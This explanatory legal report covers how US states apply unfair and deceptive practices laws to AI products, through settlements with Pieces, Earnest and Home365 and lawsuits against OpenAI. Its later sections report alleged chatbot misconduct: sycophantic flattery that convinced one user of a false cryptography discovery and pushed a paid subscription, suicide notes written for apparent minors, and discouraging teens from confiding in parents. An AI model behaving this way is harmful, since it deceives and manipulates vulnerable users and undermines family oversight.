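# State Unfair and Deceptive Practices Laws Used Against AI Products

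## What state consumer protection statutes forbid and how they are enforced

Every US state has a consumer protection statute that forbids businesses from deceiving customers, and most of these statutes also forbid unfair practices. Lawyers call them UDAP statutes, from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." In almost every state the main enforcer is the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a company and sue it on the public's behalf. Legislatures wrote these laws decades before companies sold chatbots, but attorneys general have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), and several have published explanations of why they think the laws apply.

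### Origins and general wording

State consumer protection statutes were modeled on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has prohibited unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced Section 5, and before the state statutes, most states had no office with a mandate to pursue consumer fraud. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a fifty-state survey for the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, reports that a cheated buyer was left mainly with a common-law fraud claim, which required proof of the seller's state of mind, and that the fine print in the contract often protected the seller.

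States began passing laws to fill the gap during the consumer movement of the mid-1960s, according to *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*, and most of the statutes followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Drafters worked from several model laws that borrowed language from the FTC Act, so the statutes became known as "little FTC Acts." The states also went further than Congress had. Every state gave a state agency the power to enforce the ban, and all now let consumers sue as well.

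The borrowed language is deliberately general, so that legislatures don't have to amend the statute whenever a seller invents a new form of deception. Florida's statute applies to the provision of any good, service or "thing of value," by sale "or otherwise," which is broad enough to cover a chatbot that many people use for free. In Massachusetts, the attorney general relies on a 1983 court decision that the state's statute is meant "to grow and change with the times." Protect Borrowers (2026), an advocacy group, told New York legislators that the standards are flexible enough to reach new harms without new laws. Taylor, Friedman and Waltz (2026), lawyers at a firm that advises businesses, likewise write in *Compliance in the wild west* that attorneys general need not wait for AI legislation.

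### Deception

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. Florida's courts use nearly the same test, except that they ask whether the practice works "to the consumer's detriment." Because the practice only has to be likely to mislead, the state must show how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, but it does not have to produce anyone who believed it.

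Failing to disclose a problem can also be deceptive. Oregon's statute requires a seller to disclose any known material defect when it delivers a product. The Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's...* (2024) applies that duty to hallucination, in which AI systems present false or unsupported content as fact. A developer that knows, or has reason to know, that its product regularly generates false information may break the law by not telling purchasers and users about it.

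In most states, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Carter found in 2018 that Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming were exceptions, where all or much of state enforcement depended on proof of knowledge or intent. Minnesota and North Dakota required only an intent that others rely on the deception. Requirements to prove reliance and actual injury apply mostly to private plaintiffs. Some states require consumers who sue to prove that they relied on the false statement, and most require some harm.

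### Two tests of unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if it misled nobody, and states use different tests for unfairness. The older test came out of FTC practice in the 1960s. In the version that Florida's Supreme Court adopted in 2003, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers." Because the list is joined by "or," a state can win by showing that a practice goes against public policy and is oppressive, without weighing its costs and benefits.

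Under the later test, a state must prove three things. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994, so the FTC must meet it, but states may keep the older test, and a number have.

The choice between the older test and the three-part test could decide a case about a general-purpose chatbot. Under the three-part test, the company will argue that the chatbot's large and obvious benefits outweigh whatever harm the state proves, and that adults can avoid the injury by checking answers or closing the program. Both arguments carry less weight under the older test.

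Florida pleads both tests in its suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over alleged harms to users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the older test, lists ten practices that the state considers unfair (among them inadequate safety testing and features that promote compulsive use), and alleges that they are immoral and offend public policy. Later in the same count it pleads the three-part test, quoting a 2014 decision of a Florida appeals court. That passage is a single sentence asserting that the injuries were substantial, unavoidable and not outweighed by benefits. Such brevity is common in a complaint, but the state must still show that ChatGPT's benefits do not outweigh its alleged harms, which is probably the hardest part of its case under this test.

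Florida's statute treats a breach of certain other consumer laws as a violation in itself. In a separate count, the state alleges that OpenAI broke federal rules on collecting data from children under 13 and argues that this is therefore an unfair practice under Florida law. Massachusetts has a similar provision in its consumer protection regulations.

### Unconscionability

Some statutes also ban unconscionable practices, a concept from contract law. Florida courts require both procedural unconscionability, meaning that one party lacked a meaningful choice, and substantive unconscionability, meaning that the terms unreasonably favor the other party. To show the first, Florida alleges that ChatGPT's terms of use are take-it-or-leave-it and that children have no realistic chance to bargain over them. To show the second, the state alleges that OpenAI misled users about safety and failed to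 build adequate safeguards. These last two allegations fit the substantive test awkwardly because neither describes a lopsided contract term.

Oregon's version is less about contracts. It bars a business from knowingly taking advantage of a consumer's ignorance or knowingly letting a customer enter a transaction that brings them no material benefit. The Oregon Department of Justice says using AI to do either is likely unlawful.

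### From complaint to judgment

A case usually begins with consumer complaints or a press report. Privacy World's *Old Laws New Tricks* (2026) notes that Connecticut's attorney general has asked residents to report AI-related harms. If the matter looks serious, the attorney general can send a civil investigative demand, which is an order to hand over documents or testimony before a lawsuit is filed. An AI company will probably be asked about test results, error rates and internal discussion of known faults, because these help show whether its claims were true and what it knew. The strength of this power varies by state, and Carter lists fuller pre-suit investigation among the reforms that states should consider.

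The company then presents its evidence, disputes the state's reading of the law, and tries to negotiate terms with the state. Many investigations end in an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement in which the company promises to follow stated terms, usually without admitting a violation. No judge decides whether the company broke the law, but breaking the promise can still have legal consequences. Under the Texas statute, for example, a later breach is prima facie evidence of a violation.

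If talks fail, the attorney general sues, normally in state court. In New York, the attorney general must first notify the company and give it ten days to argue in writing against a suit, unless the state needs urgent preliminary relief and notice would harm the public interest.

A state that wins can ask for three main remedies. An injunction orders the company to stop the practice and can affect how a product is designed. Florida, for example, wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Restitution returns consumers' money. A civil penalty goes to the state and is meant to deter violations, since a business that risked only refunds would have little to lose by breaking the law. For a free chatbot, the penalty may be the only large sum at stake, because users have little money to get back.

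### Counting violations

Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew, or merely should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. It is harder to determine what counts as one violation.

Suppose a company ran 20 misleading advertisements in Florida for a chatbot, and 50,000 Floridians each had 40 conversations with it.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
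|---|---|---|
| an advertisement | 20 | $200,000 |
| a user | 50,000 | $500 million |
| a conversation | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

The conduct is the same in each row. These amounts are maximums, and a judge would be very unlikely to impose anything close to the last one, which would also invite a challenge under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. But the range helps explain why companies settle. It also shows that the statutory maximum per violation is a poor guide to a state's leverage. A state with a $1,000 cap that counted users could seek $50 million from this company, 250 times what Florida could get by counting advertisements.

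The theory of the case probably affects how violations are counted. A deception claim rests on statements, so it is natural to count advertisements. If the claim is that the product itself is unfair, it is more natural to count users or conversations. In its request for relief, Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation but does not specify which of these to count.

### Differences between states

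No two states have identical statutes. Carter's survey is still a useful guide to them, though she writes as an advocate for stronger laws and her data are from March 2018. At that date, 45 states and the District of Columbia had a broad ban on deception that both the state and consumers could enforce. Fewer had an equivalent ban on unfairness, and six (Colorado, Delaware, Minnesota, Nevada, South Dakota and Virginia) had no general ban on unfair or unconscionable practices. Colorado and Minnesota have since added one.

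New York's main consumer protection statute covered only deception until December 2025, when the state enacted the FAIR Business Practices Act, which added unfair and "abusive" practices. The Act's unfairness standard follows the FTC's three-part test. Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) notes that only a handful of states target abusive practices. New York's definition includes taking unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding of a product's risks, or of their reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests. A state could try either ground in a case over a chatbot that poses as an adviser or a friend, but the wording is too new to know how courts will read it.

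Some statutes exempt whole industries. Carter counted nine states that exempted most lenders, 21 that exempted insurers completely or almost completely, and 14 that exempted all or most utilities. Florida was among the nine, so a state that can sue a chatbot maker may be unable to use the same statute against a bank whose AI system misleads borrowers. Courts have sometimes widened these exemptions. Fleet Bank advertised a "fixed" credit card rate of 8.5 percent, then told customers who had moved their balances that it could rise to as much as 11.5 percent. In 2004 Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected the customers' UDAP claim because a federal agency regulated the bank, even though that agency had declined to act.

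Some statutes reach only purchases for personal, family or household use, an important limit for AI because so many systems are sold to hospitals, employers and landlords. The Oregon Department of Justice offers a partial way around this. It maintains that a misrepresentation can be actionable even if the company never made it directly to the consumer, so a developer may be liable to people further down the supply chain. New York's legislature moved in the opposite direction with a March 2026 amendment, which deleted language that would have counted injury to non-consumers and kept the existing rule that the conduct must be consumer-oriented (Hinshaw, *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act*, 2026).

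Private plaintiffs face the greatest obstacles. In 2018 more than twenty states required a loss of money or property, which would shut out someone whose complaint is an invasion of privacy. Seven required proof that the practice affected the public at large, and ten barred UDAP class actions in their own courts. In Florida a consumer who sued in good faith and lost could have to pay the company's legal fees. Only New York's attorney general can enforce the state's new bans on unfair and abusive practices. As a result, only the state is in a position to sue under the UDAP statute over many of the harms that people attribute to AI products.

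### What attorneys general have told AI companies

Several attorneys general have published advisories that apply these laws to AI. An advisory gives an attorney general's reading of a statute, which courts may reject. But a company that ignored the advisory will find it harder to argue in a lawsuit that it could not have known its conduct was unlawful.

Massachusetts issued the first such advisory in April 2024. The Attorney General's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection...* maintains that AI systems are subject to the law like other products, despite their "novelty, complexity and claimed inscrutability." Its examples of unfair or deceptive practices include advertising a system as fully automated when people do part of the work, and making untested claims that it is as accurate as a human or free from bias. Substantiation, the evidence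 a seller has for a claim, is therefore part of the case.

Other examples concern how the product performs. A supplier may violate the statute by selling a system that does not work for its advertised purpose, or that works in testing but is not robust enough for real conditions. The advisory also quotes a decision in which a state court called a product's failure to perform particularly unfair where ordinary users cannot detect the weakness or where warnings cannot adequately cure it. Under that reasoning, a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" would not always be enough. According to a footnote, the office expects to amend or expand the document as AI and the law develop.

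Oregon's guidance of December 24, 2024 rests on a weaker statute. Carter ranked Oregon's prohibitions among the three weakest in the country because they consist largely of specific forbidden acts. The Oregon Department of Justice therefore matches AI conduct to acts on the list. A ban on misrepresenting a product's characteristics covers a chatbot that falsely claims to be human. A ban on false claims of sponsorship covers AI-generated reviews and fake celebrity endorsements, and a ban on misleading discounts covers an AI-written "flash sale" that runs all year. Even a list of specific acts can cover varied AI conduct if its items are general enough. The guidance loosely describes AI as products that pass the Turing Test, meaning that people cannot tell their behavior from a human's. Software that screens rental applications, one of the guidance's own examples, would hardly qualify.

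California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued two advisories on January 13, 2025, one for health care and one for businesses generally. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025) reports that the advisories covered companies' existing duties, such as those under anti-discrimination statutes, and new AI laws that had taken effect on January 1. Bonta said companies must be fully accountable for their decisions. The general advisory also covers the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

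Connecticut followed in February 2026 with a memorandum from Attorney General William Tong. According to EPIC's *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026), it covers the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act and its civil rights, privacy and antitrust laws. Connecticut had no statewide AI law at the time. Privacy World, which writes for companies, advised its readers to use the memorandum as a guide to compliance and to where the state might focus enforcement.

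## Settlements over accuracy claims and automated decisions

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells generative AI software to hospitals, over an accuracy figure in its advertising. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) called it the first settlement over generative AI that an attorney general had reached under a state consumer protection act. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with a lender over the lender's use of automated models to decide who got a student loan. Both companies denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on either state's allegations.

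### The Pieces agreement

Pieces' software uses patients' electronic health records to draft summaries and clinical notes for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement...* (2024). An invented detail in a summary, such as a drug the patient never took, could affect treatment. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equivalent. The company also promoted its methods for limiting errors, which Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements* describes as "highly tuned adversarial AI" and oversight by board-certified clinicians.

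Attorney General Ken Paxton's office announced its investigation had found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. The press release did not explain the finding or give test results, an error count or an estimate of the true rate. The agreement itself, an assurance of voluntary compliance, does not use the phrase "likely inaccurate". In it, the state alleged that the company's claims may have been false, misleading or deceptive. An outsider can't tell whether investigators found hallucinations that Pieces had missed or simply thought its evidence was too weak.

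Pieces accepted these duties:

- When it advertises a metric such as a hallucination rate, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.
- It may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products.
- It must give customers documentation on the data and models behind each product, the product's intended use and known limitations, and misuses that could cause errors or harm people.
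- It must give hospital staff enough information to judge how far to rely on the output.

The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces can ask the state to rescind it after one. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the agreement includes no financial penalty. Texas still has some leverage, because the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Section 17.58 — Voluntary Compliance* allows the state to reopen at any time a matter it closed with an assurance.

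### The company's reply

Pieces objected almost immediately that the press release misrepresented the agreement. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company argued that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that no evidence shows any risk to the public. It said the agreement covers only how it reported hallucination rates under a severity scale that it had spent several years developing, in an industry with no common standard. It described signing as a show of "leadership, transparency, and collaboration." Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its stated rate was accurate.

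Pieces had a fair complaint about the tone of the release from Paxton's office. The office wrote that its investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims." A casual reader could take that for an official ruling, but the company had admitted nothing and no judge had weighed the evidence. The release also came about a week after Pieces announced a $25 million funding round that included two health systems, so the publicity may have hurt the company more than the agreement did.

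The objection about safety is weaker because Pieces agreed to tell customers how its products could lead to harm, even if the state's allegations were confined to hallucination rates. A severe hallucination in a hospital note could also endanger a patient.

### Why a consumer law covered sales to hospitals

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* drew attention to the state's use of a consumer statute against Pieces, which sold to institutions rather than consumers. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act is broad enough for this because, as the law firm Goodwin's *Texas AG Enters Into Settlement With Provider of Gen AI Tools* (2024) explains, it covers misstatements that a company makes to sell a service or induce a contract.

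The Act counts a corporation as a consumer unless it has assets of $25 million or more. Large hospital systems exceed that limit, so they probably couldn't sue Pieces under the Act. The limit doesn't apply to the attorney general, who enforces a ban on deception in "any trade or commerce." If a product is sold mainly to large hospitals, the state may be the only party able to sue under the Act. The same case would be much harder to bring in a state whose statute covers only household purchases.

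### How much evidence a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs

The calculation below illustrates what it would take to substantiate the advertised rate. Texas published no such calculation, so this one does not represent the state's reasoning.

Suppose reviewers check *n* independent, randomly chosen notes and find no severe hallucination. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Fierce Healthcare reported that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, and the last column applies each bound to that number.

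| Notes reviewed, none with a severe error | Upper bound on the rate | Severe errors in 5.4 million summaries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,620 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 162 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 54 |

A review of 1,000 notes that finds no severe errors supports only a claim that the severe error rate is below 0.3 percent. Software with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the advertised figure, would pass that review about 37 percent of the time. Supporting the advertised figure takes about 300,000 notes with no severe errors. At ten minutes a note, reviewing them would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for 25 people. If the reviewers found even one severe error, the upper bound on the error rate would rise to about 1.6 per 100,000. Pieces had certainly produced enough summaries to draw such a sample, but it is less clear whether anyone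 had carefully checked that many.

Even a sample of that size would not settle the matter, because the rate depends on what reviewers call "severe." Pieces wrote its own severity scale, and reclassifying a borderline error as "moderate" lowers the rate without any change in the software. The unit also matters, since 1 error in 100,000 statements is about 1 in 5,000 summaries if each summary contains 20 factual statements. The rate also depends on whether a company counts errors before or after its clinicians correct the drafts.

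Reviewers also miss errors. To spot an invented diagnosis, they have to compare the note with the patient's chart, and they have little reason to do so when the note reads fluently. If they catch only half of severe errors, the company needs 600,000 notes in which they find none. Relying on hospital staff to report errors would be cheaper, but it would leave out every error that nobody noticed.

The assurance deals with part of this problem. A hospital that knows how a figure is defined and calculated can judge it, and an auditor could test it. But a company can explain a figure and still have little evidence for it, so the ban on unsubstantiated claims is probably the more demanding term.

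A claim about an error rate is also easier to challenge than the errors themselves. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which hallucinations alone would not raise issues under federal consumer protection law, since they stem from technical limits. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general objected that hallucinations may eventually become avoidable and so reflect developers' design choices. Texas did not need to take a position on this because its case concerned the error rate that Pieces advertised.

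### Earnest and automated lending decisions

Earnest Operations makes and refinances private student loans. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement much like the Texas one, the state's allegations were mainly about how Earnest's models and the people working with them affected applicants. The state did not accuse Earnest of exaggerating how well its models worked.

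Earnest's models scored each applicant and recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Until September 2017, the refinancing model gave weight to the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which former students of the applicant's college default on their loans. The state alleged that this variable, though apparently neutral, had a disparate impact because it was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate "knockout rule" rejected anyone without at least a green card before Earnest considered their ability to repay.

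Human judgment was also part of the problem. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendations, and Earnest had no written policy on when they should. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the model's score called for a higher rate. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions, which would have carried the underwriters' inconsistencies into the software. The company allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but its compliance officer never received a certification.

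Federal law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision. Earnest's employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times omitted some of the real ones, including education variables that had lowered applicants' scores. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to explain the rejection but could not see why the model had rejected the applicant.

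"AI" has a broad meaning in this settlement. The refinancing model began as a scorecard with hand-picked variables and weights, and the agreement covers any algorithmic program Earnest uses for automated lending decisions. Companies that use nothing more advanced than a scoring formula could face the same claims.

Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had violated the state's consumer protection statute, Chapter 93A, both because it had violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and because its practices were unfair or deceptive in their own right. To support the second theory, the state argued that Earnest had referred to its underwriting technology in advertisements, and that consumers reasonably expected it to use that technology lawfully, with safeguards against discrimination. If courts accepted this ambitious argument, almost any advertisement for an automated decision system would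 carry an implied promise of legal compliance. Earnest settled, so no court ruled on it in this case.

Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The attorney general may spend the money for any lawful purpose, including payments to consumers, but the agreement does not reserve any of it for rejected applicants.

The required changes to Earnest's business are far more detailed than those in the Texas agreement. Earnest must set up an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions. It must test its underwriting models and knockout rules for fair lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. It must also keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results, and retain records of lending decisions for four years.

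Some terms restrict the models directly. Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank as an input, and it may not automatically reject applicants who lack a green card. It must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, so that it can give accurate reasons for a rejection. This requirement could rule out a more accurate model whose decisions nobody can explain. Earnest must also review its own compliance within 180 days, correct any failures, report the results to the state, and then report annually for three more years. Because hiring an outside reviewer is optional, the state will depend heavily on the company's own account, though it can demand the underlying data on Massachusetts consumers.

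Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell said her office's settlement with Earnest would put lenders "on notice" (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). In their 2026 comment to the FTC, the attorneys general cited the settlement as an example of how states can hold lenders accountable, and said Earnest had used "discriminatory AI technology." Earnest has never admitted that, and the settlement is not a legal precedent.

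### A landlord's AI platform

Pennsylvania settled a different kind of case in May 2025, with Home365, a property management company that uses AI. Its platform automates tasks such as handling and assigning maintenance requests, according to Multifamily Dive. Tenants blamed the platform for repair delays and the leasing of unsafe homes. Attorney General Dave Sunday said in his office's *AG Sunday Reaches Settlement with Property Management Company Regarding A.I.-Based Platform* that those who choose to use AI must "ensure it is working effectively."

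The alleged violations would have been the same if a person had mishandled the requests. Pennsylvania alleged that Home365 had failed to provide habitable housing, heat, water and timely repairs, and had kept security deposits it owed tenants. The state therefore did not need to show how the software worked or why it failed. Home365 agreed to change its practices and pay $45,000, including $30,000 in restitution. Tenants who had already complained were to receive between $375 and $10,450 each. Neither the Pieces nor the Earnest agreement guarantees direct repayment of this kind.

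Pieces remains the standard example of a case over AI accuracy claims. The law firm Benesch still used it to illustrate state enforcement in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), almost two years after the settlement. In July 2026, Taylor and colleagues advised companies to substantiate claims about AI performance and accuracy before making them, but the enforcement they described had largely shifted to chatbots that pose as doctors, endanger children or produce sexual images without consent.

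## Warnings and lawsuits over chatbot safety

Attorneys general sent two joint letters about chatbot safety in 2025. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026, and by late October ten other states had sued OpenAI. Unlike Pieces, which had advertised an error rate that a state could check, OpenAI spoke of safety mostly in general terms. The states therefore also have to argue from how ChatGPT behaves and how the company designed and tested it.

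### The letters of 2025

Forty-four attorneys general, two of them from US territories, signed the first letter on August 25, 2025. The National Association of Attorneys General sent it to the chief executives of Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, among others. The signers cited press reports of chatbots that had sexually suggestive conversations with minors or manipulated them emotionally. They asked companies to design products with a parent's care but proposed no specific enforcement action. The signers included the attorneys general of Kentucky, Florida and six of the eight states that sued OpenAI together in October 2026, but not those of Kansas, Montana or Texas.

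In December 2025, 42 attorneys general (40 by the law firm Fox Rothschild's count) wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of answering accurately or safely. The attorneys general called such outputs "dark patterns," a term for designs that manipulate users. They argued that state law already requires companies to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They added that a chatbot may break other laws if it urges someone to commit a crime or gives mental health advice without a license.

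The attorneys general demanded that companies test for sycophantic and delusional outputs, set up recall procedures, make named executives responsible, and keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type. They also demanded that companies accept independent audits that regulators could read, let academics evaluate systems before release without retaliation, and publish safety test results. They wanted an answer in January 2026.

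A company can ignore a letter like this without penalty, but not a civil investigative demand. The letter also cannot add duties to a statute. A general ban on unfair practices does not mention audits before release, so a state would have to persuade a judge that skipping them was unfair. Like the states' advisories, the letters are more useful as evidence that a company knew of a problem, which helps a state seeking penalties for willful violations.

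### Eleven states sue

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection, privacy and children's online safety laws.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The first four counts rest on the state's UDAP statute. The suit has ten counts in all, including negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case was in federal court for part of the summer before a judge sent it back to state court, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported.

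On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

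Texas followed on October 23, with one count under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and another under a state law on children's online safety. Its petition repeats almost word for word Florida's charge that OpenAI owes its rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users." The shared text suggests that the ten suits against OpenAI came from far fewer than ten investigations. Suing separately still helps the states, because a loss in Idaho would not bind a judge in Iowa, and OpenAI has to defend itself in every case.

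Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate when he filed the Texas case. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, pointed out that Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign, owns the competing chatbot Grok, and that Texas had taken no action over the sexual deepfakes Grok let users make. By then California had opened an investigation, and 35 attorneys general had demanded that Musk's company do more to stop the deepfakes. These circumstances are a reason to read the state's press releases skeptically, but they don't affect whether OpenAI's statements were true.

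Florida and Texas both want to hold Altman personally liable, which Smalley (2026) called unusual in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. Florida alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled staff who wanted more safety testing. The state will need to prove that kind of direct involvement, because running a company does not by itself make an executive liable for its actions.

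### Claims that ChatGPT is safe and reliable

The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of "falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe to use" and of advertising it as able to handle complex tasks while knowing that it often gives false or dangerous information. The eight October suits make the same two claims.

OpenAI's obvious defense is that many of the statements Florida quotes are puffery, the legal term for praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. It has a good argument about some of them. When OpenAI writes that safety is "core to our mission," it describes an aim, and Florida would have difficulty proving that the company doesn't have that aim. Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" also sounds like salesmanship, although someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain might take it more literally.

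Other statements are specific enough to be false. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states object to the 12+ and 13+ age classifications OpenAI claimed for its app. A court could compare a rating with what the app actually shows a 13-year-old. Florida also cites a pledge to give a safety research team 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, and alleges that the team got 1 or 2 percent. Company records should show how much the team received. It is harder to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, since few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker allocates computing power.

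Florida quotes one measurable performance claim, that OpenAI's agent beats humans "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks, but offers no evidence that the claim was wrong. Its evidence of unreliability is more general: lawyers fined for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, bad tax advice, and an international study in which several companies' AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45 percent of the time. Florida will probably have to tie ChatGPT's errors to a specific promise OpenAI made to win on reliability.

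### Failure to warn

Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong" and that the company hid dangers to children, including self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline. Such claims about omissions avoid the puffery defense because they can succeed even when everything in the advertisement is true or too vague to test.

OpenAI will point to the warnings it does give, which have helped it in court before. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. But the ChatGPT user in that case was a journalist who knew about the warnings and doubted the answer. Parents also learn nothing about self-harm from a notice that ChatGPT makes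 mistakes.

Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew of the danger. The report acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe prompts by "giving advice on committing crimes." This is good evidence of knowledge, but OpenAI published the report, so the company can deny hiding anything. Florida's best reply is that hardly any ChatGPT users read technical reports, and that a warning has to reach the people at risk.

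### OpenAI's account of its safeguards

OpenAI has publicly answered the states mainly by describing what it does for teenagers. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. The company also says that ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks, that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

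The usage figures are weak evidence against the allegations. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also confide in it at night. Average use can be low even if a small group uses it for hours, and the states' worst cases are about that group.

Florida disputes the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI requires under-18s to have permission, but Florida alleges that the free version has no age check and that nobody verifies the ages paying users enter, which would let children bypass the rule. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, but Florida says they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations."

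Some of Florida's own evidence on this point is out of date. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT directly by posing as teenagers. They got it to write plans for drug use and extreme dieting, and suicide notes for an imaginary 13-year-old. The group published these results in August 2025, a month before the parental controls were released. A court deciding on penalties for past conduct can give the results full weight, but one deciding whether to order new safeguards will want to know what ChatGPT does now.

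### Human-like design

Florida's third kind of claim alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win trust and keep people talking. The state says ChatGPT speaks in the first person, expresses sympathy and agrees with users, who then confide in it and stay longer. Longer conversations allegedly give OpenAI more training data and push some users toward paid subscriptions. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told the chatbot.

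Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, talked about mathematics with ChatGPT for weeks. It told him that he had made a discovery that broke modern cryptography, and when he asked if it was role-playing, it assured him that it was not. It also said he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 percent.

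One case does not prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do this. Florida calls sycophancy a "feature." OpenAI says an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous," and it withdrew the update within days. Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no, but that ratio means little without knowing how often yes was the right answer. Internal documents on why OpenAI chose a particular tone, and whether it measured how that tone affected the time people spent using ChatGPT, would be much better evidence, and the states can demand them as their suits go forward.

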